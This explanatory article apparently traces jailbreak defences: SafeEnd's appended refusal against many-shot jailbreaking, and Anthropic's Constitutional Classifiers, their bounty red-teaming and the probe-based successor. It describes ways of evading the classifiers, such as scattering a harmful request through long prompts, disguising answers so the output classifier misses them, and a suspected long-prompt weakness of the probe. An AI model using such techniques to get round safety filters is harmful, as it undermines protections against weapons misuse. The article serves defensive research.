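Chen and colleagues' defence, SafeEnd, needs no training. It adds one fixed example, a harmful request followed by a clear refusal, to the end of every prompt, after the user's question. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the attack's success rate from 63.5% to 4.2%. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were already fairly resistant, with the attack succeeding about 10% of the time, and SafeEnd brought both rates below 5%.

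The position of the example made most of the difference:

| Position of the refusal | Success rate on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5% |
| Before the attack | 58.0% |
| In the middle of the attack | 42.5% |
| After the final question | 4.2% |

This helps to explain Anthropic's results. Anthropic placed its 20 refusals before the attack, where they had little effect, and its warnings both before and after it. Anil and colleagues did not test the two warnings separately, but the one after the attack may have produced most of the effect.

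Research on other jailbreaks supports this reading. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), researchers padded several jailbreaks with extra text and found that safety instructions at the start of the prompt became less effective as the padding grew longer. Eventually the model did worse with the instructions than without them. Defences that adjusted the model's internal activity at every token kept working.

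Chen and colleagues instead proposed that the refusal acts like a training step, reversing the drift that the harmful examples cause in the model's activity at the question. That cannot be literally right, because models of this kind process text from left to right. Words added after the question cannot change the activity at the question, only what comes later, including the answer. The defence may work simply because the refusal is the last thing the model reads before it replies.

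Unlike Anthropic, the team measured the defence's side effects. Average scores on seven tests of general ability and long documents barely changed, and the extra text added about 0.05 seconds per query. Wrongful refusals rose by less than half a percentage point on both tests for Llama, but doubled from 1.6% to 3.2% on one of the two tests for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba.

Chen and colleagues labelled their main comparison as a test with 32 examples, but its attack success rates without a defence match the peaks in a separate test, which came at 64 examples for Llama and 256 for Qwen. SafeEnd kept success rates at or below 4.2% across that whole range on all four models in the separate test. All the attacks in the main comparison came from earlier work, so they do not show how well SafeEnd would work against a prompt designed to defeat it.

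SafeEnd also works only when the defender controls the prompt. A company that sells access to a model can add the example to every query, but people who download an open model can leave it out. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it protects the model in more settings, although Ackerman and Panickssery pointed out that anyone who has the weights can train the protection away.

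## From the paper to the Safeguards Research Team

After fine-tuning failed to change the attack's exponent, Anthropic's jailbreak researchers turned to a defence in which separate models check the main model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes the resulting system of the same name.

Some of the groundwork dates from 2024. In *Jailbreak defense in a narrow domain*, Tony Wang and colleagues studied how to stop a model from helping with a single subject, bomb-making, and proposed a classifier that reads a conversation's transcript. Five of the ten authors had worked on the many-shot paper, including Mrinank Sharma and Ethan Perez. Sharma and Perez also joined Alwin Peng on *Rapid response*, which is about patching defences after seeing only a few examples of a new jailbreak.

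Anthropic also ran a two-month bounty programme on the security platform HackerOne, paying outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks. Participants attacked a prototype of the new classifiers. The programme took place sometime between June 2024, when the model under attack came out, and January 2025.

### Written rules and two classifiers

The system starts with a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is on the permitted side, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals is on the other. The researchers turn the list into training data in four steps:

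1. A model trained to be helpful but not harmless writes questions for every category, with both harmless and harmful answers.
2. Language models and other tools translate and paraphrase this material, or recast it in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new attacks, including very long ones.
4. The researchers add ordinary harmless text, which teaches the classifiers what to leave alone.

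To cover a new danger, the team can edit the list and generate fresh data.

Both classifiers are language models that the researchers fine-tuned on this data. The input classifier reads the user's whole prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it, gives each token a score, and stops the answer when a score passes a threshold. It doesn't receive the prompt, so the invented exchanges in a many-shot jailbreak, however many there are, can't influence it as they influence the main model. Sharma and colleagues list many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks that this classifier mitigates.

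The output classifier has to judge an answer before the answer is finished. The researchers therefore trained it to predict, at every token, whether the complete text would turn out to be harmful:

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + sum over all tokens of (error in the harm prediction)

The first term rewards ordinary text prediction and keeps the classifier from drifting too far from a normal language model. The constant λ sets its weight. For the harm prediction p, they blended two quantities:

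p = (1 − ω) × (score at this token) + ω × (highest score so far)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Training on the highest score so far matches how the classifier works in practice, because a single score above the threshold ends the answer. But only one token per answer then contributes to learning, which can make training unstable, so the researchers began with the individual scores.

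### Two months of attacks on the prototype

Anthropic invited 405 of the bounty programme's 800 applicants, and 183 took an active part. They tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by the prototype, to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers. A jailbreak could earn up to $15,000. A grading model scored each answer for relevant detail and counted it as a success if it scored at least half the average for answers from a model without safeguards.

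The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions at half detail, but nine contained answers to more than six. When an answer had to match the full detail of the unguarded model, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best participant reached six only by pooling several reports. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found a bug that showed participants up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

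Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to make a weapon would need many correct answers in a row. In their simplified model, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, matching the best participant's six out of ten. At that rate, the attacker would get ten detailed answers in a row about 0.6% of the time. The model treats the steps as independent, and real attackers can try again after a failure, so it is more useful for explaining the focus on universal jailbreaks than for estimating the risk.

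The researchers also reran a random sample of the participants' prompts against different set-ups:

| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Safety training only | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first rate is low because participants reworded the questions so heavily that even a model without safeguards often gave nothing useful. Still, the classifiers removed nearly all of the remaining successes, while safety training had removed very few.

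The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app, which would have made it unusable as a product. A system that refuses so many harmless requests can also stop attackers more easily.

### A usable version and a public test

For the improved version, the researchers expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds, and built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested it against thousands of machine-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the attacks by itself and 95% with the classifiers. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. The refusal rate for harmless chemistry questions rose more noticeably. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

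As of January 2025, human attackers had tested only the version that refused too much, which withstood them, and not the one that refused little. Anthropic then ran a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February, again on chemical weapons, with eight questions. Nearly 14,000 people tried it, and 339 got past at least one question, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the paper. Nobody cleared all eight in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. The four shared $55,000 in prizes.

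Anthropic argued that the demonstration was easier to beat than a real product would be. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in practice it could update them and investigate users who kept setting them off. The second argument is weaker than the first because monitoring, though good at catching someone who fails hundreds of times, is less likely to catch someone who arrives with a working jailbreak.

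### How much the 2024 paper contributed

The best evidence that many-shot jailbreaking led to the classifiers is a passage about fine-tuning. Sharma and colleagues wrote that training a model on known attacks leaves it vulnerable to universal jailbreaks, and gave many-shot jailbreaking as one of two examples. In their own early experiments, such training had also failed to generalize reliably from text to code. They wrote that "these limitations led us to explore classifier-based safeguards".

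They also cited the 2024 paper as one source of the jailbreaks in their automated tests, but the 95% figure pools many kinds of attack, so it doesn't measure how well the classifiers stop many-shot jailbreaking. They noted that many-shot jailbreaking was absent from the successful attacks in the bounty programme. This is weak evidence of protection, because participants knew how the system was built and may have put little effort into an attack that makes harmful intent obvious. Some did try attacks with a few examples.

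Nine people co-wrote both papers: Cem Anil, Joe Benton, Samuel Bowman, Jared Kaplan, Francesco Mosconi, Jesse Mu, Ethan Perez, Mrinank Sharma and Meg Tong. Mu, Sharma and Tong were among the equal lead contributors to the classifier paper, and Sharma and Perez advised the project. Anil, who led the 2024 work, had a smaller part in the classifier paper, whose statement of contributions covers him only in a general line about feedback, discussions and writing.

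Sharma and colleagues described the classifier project as part of Anthropic's commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the release of more capable models to stronger safeguards. One of the policy's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use CBRN weapons. Anthropic hoped the classifiers would let it release models past that threshold. The policy dates from 2023, so the company would have needed a defence against jailbreaks even if nobody had studied long prompts.

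The two projects also dealt with different harms. Anil and colleagues had measured deception, discrimination, hateful content, regulated goods and insults. A classifier trained on rules about weapons is not trained to stop an insult or a fraudulent letter, however the attacker obtained it. For most of the harms the 2024 paper tested, the new system added no protection to the model's existing safety training.

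### The team

Sharma and colleagues signed the classifier paper as the Safeguards Research Team. Anthropic formally introduced the team soon after releasing Constitutional Classifiers, with Sharma as its head. The other members were Scott Goodfriend, Erik Jones, Taesung Lee, Euan Ong, Alwin Peng, Ted Sumers, Meg Tong, Jerry Wei and Giulio Zhou. All ten except Jones had co-written the classifier paper, but only Sharma and Tong had also co-written the 2024 paper. The team therefore grew directly out of the classifier project, and the many-shot work was one of several influences on that project.

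The attack did have a place in the team's plans. A third-party summary, *Introducing Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team*, groups the planned work under four headings:

- **Defences:** Constitutional Classifiers, and classifiers that use a model's internal activity.
- **Finding weaknesses:** many-shot jailbreaking, jailbreaks that use images, automated red teaming, and best-of-N jailbreaking, which tries many variations of a request until one works.
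- **Monitoring:** cheap ways to watch for misuse, including Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing how people use its models.
- **Response:** rapid response to new jailbreaks, and documents that set out the case for a system's safety.

The agenda covered misaligned behaviour by models as well as misuse by people. Anthropic placed the team close to its larger Safeguards organisation, which builds and runs the protections in its products, so that researchers would learn quickly whether their ideas worked.

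Sharma resigned from Anthropic in 2026, saying he wanted work that better reflected his values, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. It is unclear who took over the research team. Willison (2026) identified Dave Orr as Head of Safeguards in June, but that title appears to refer to the larger organisation. Anthropic's job listing *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs* describes a new team that tests novel safety methods before they go into products. Its remit overlaps with the research team's, but it is unclear how the two are related.

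### Constitutional Classifiers++

In January 2026, before Sharma left, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented a successor that needed less compute. The researchers had found two weaknesses in the first design. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through a long, harmless-looking prompt, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. The output classifier could miss these disguised answers because it never saw the question.

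Attacks like these can make the model less capable. The researchers tested two that scattered the request and also disguised the answer in ways a reader could decode without the question. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other cut it to 49%. The gap worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability even less.

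They first replaced the old pair of classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It used 50% more compute than the old pair. They then added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and passes only the suspicious part, about 10%, to the exchange classifier.

In the final version, a linear probe does the screening. A probe computes a weighted sum of the main model's internal activity, which the model has already produced in writing its answer, so the extra cost is close to zero. In the researchers' example, based on Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier about 8 billion. During training, they averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger it. When the probe's score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, the larger classifier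 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × (probe) + 0.45 × (classifier)

Paid attackers tested each version with eight CBRN questions. The researchers counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of them with half the detail.

| System | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
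|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the clearest result. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that the final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. It uses slightly less than one twenty-eighth as much as the original design. They also contrast its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38 percentage points in the 2025 paper. But their rebuilt version of the original design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the new architecture. The final system refused slightly more than the two versions before it.

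The gain in security is less certain. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed 1.7 serious weaknesses on average, so finding only one does not show further progress. The researchers also changed the rewards, half of the questions and the guarded model between rounds. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage version, with considerable effort.

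Cunningham and colleagues did not cite the many-shot paper, and only Kaplan, Perez and Sharma co-wrote both. But the new design may be vulnerable to the attack in a new way. The original output classifier did not read the examples in a long prompt, whereas the exchange classifier does, and the probe reads internal activity that the examples can alter. In the small models that Chen and colleagues studied, harmful examples moved this activity closer to that typical of harmless requests. If the same happened in Cunningham's system, the probe might fail to pass the exchange on. Cunningham and colleagues cut the prompts in their main tests of the probe to 20,000 tokens, less than a third of the length of the longest many-shot prompts tested in 2024. Those tests therefore do not show whether longer prompts could cause this failure, though the human attackers may have tried some.

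### Safeguards in late 2026

By then classifiers of this kind were already part of Anthropic's products. According to the hiring post *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, the company had applied a stricter safety standard to Claude Opus 4 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and its Safeguards team was building constitutional classifiers and probes to run over every conversation with its Opus models. Anthropic exempted some users after checking them by hand, paid for reports of universal jailbreaks, and hired outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for new ones. It had also prepared several ways to respond quickly, the approach Peng and colleagues had studied in 2024.

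On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released its most capable model to date under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model with looser safeguards, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for it (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The prototype's 44% refusal rate had shown that a filter strict enough for the public will also obstruct some legitimate specialists, and offering two versions eases that problem.

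Fable 5, an earlier version, could respond to a sensitive question by handing the conversation to a less capable model instead of refusing. This happened with too many harmless biology questions, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that an update had cut such switches by about 85% in the company's tests.

Anthropic described the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5 as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a reported jailbreak prompted the US government in June 2026 to place export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days, and that Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.
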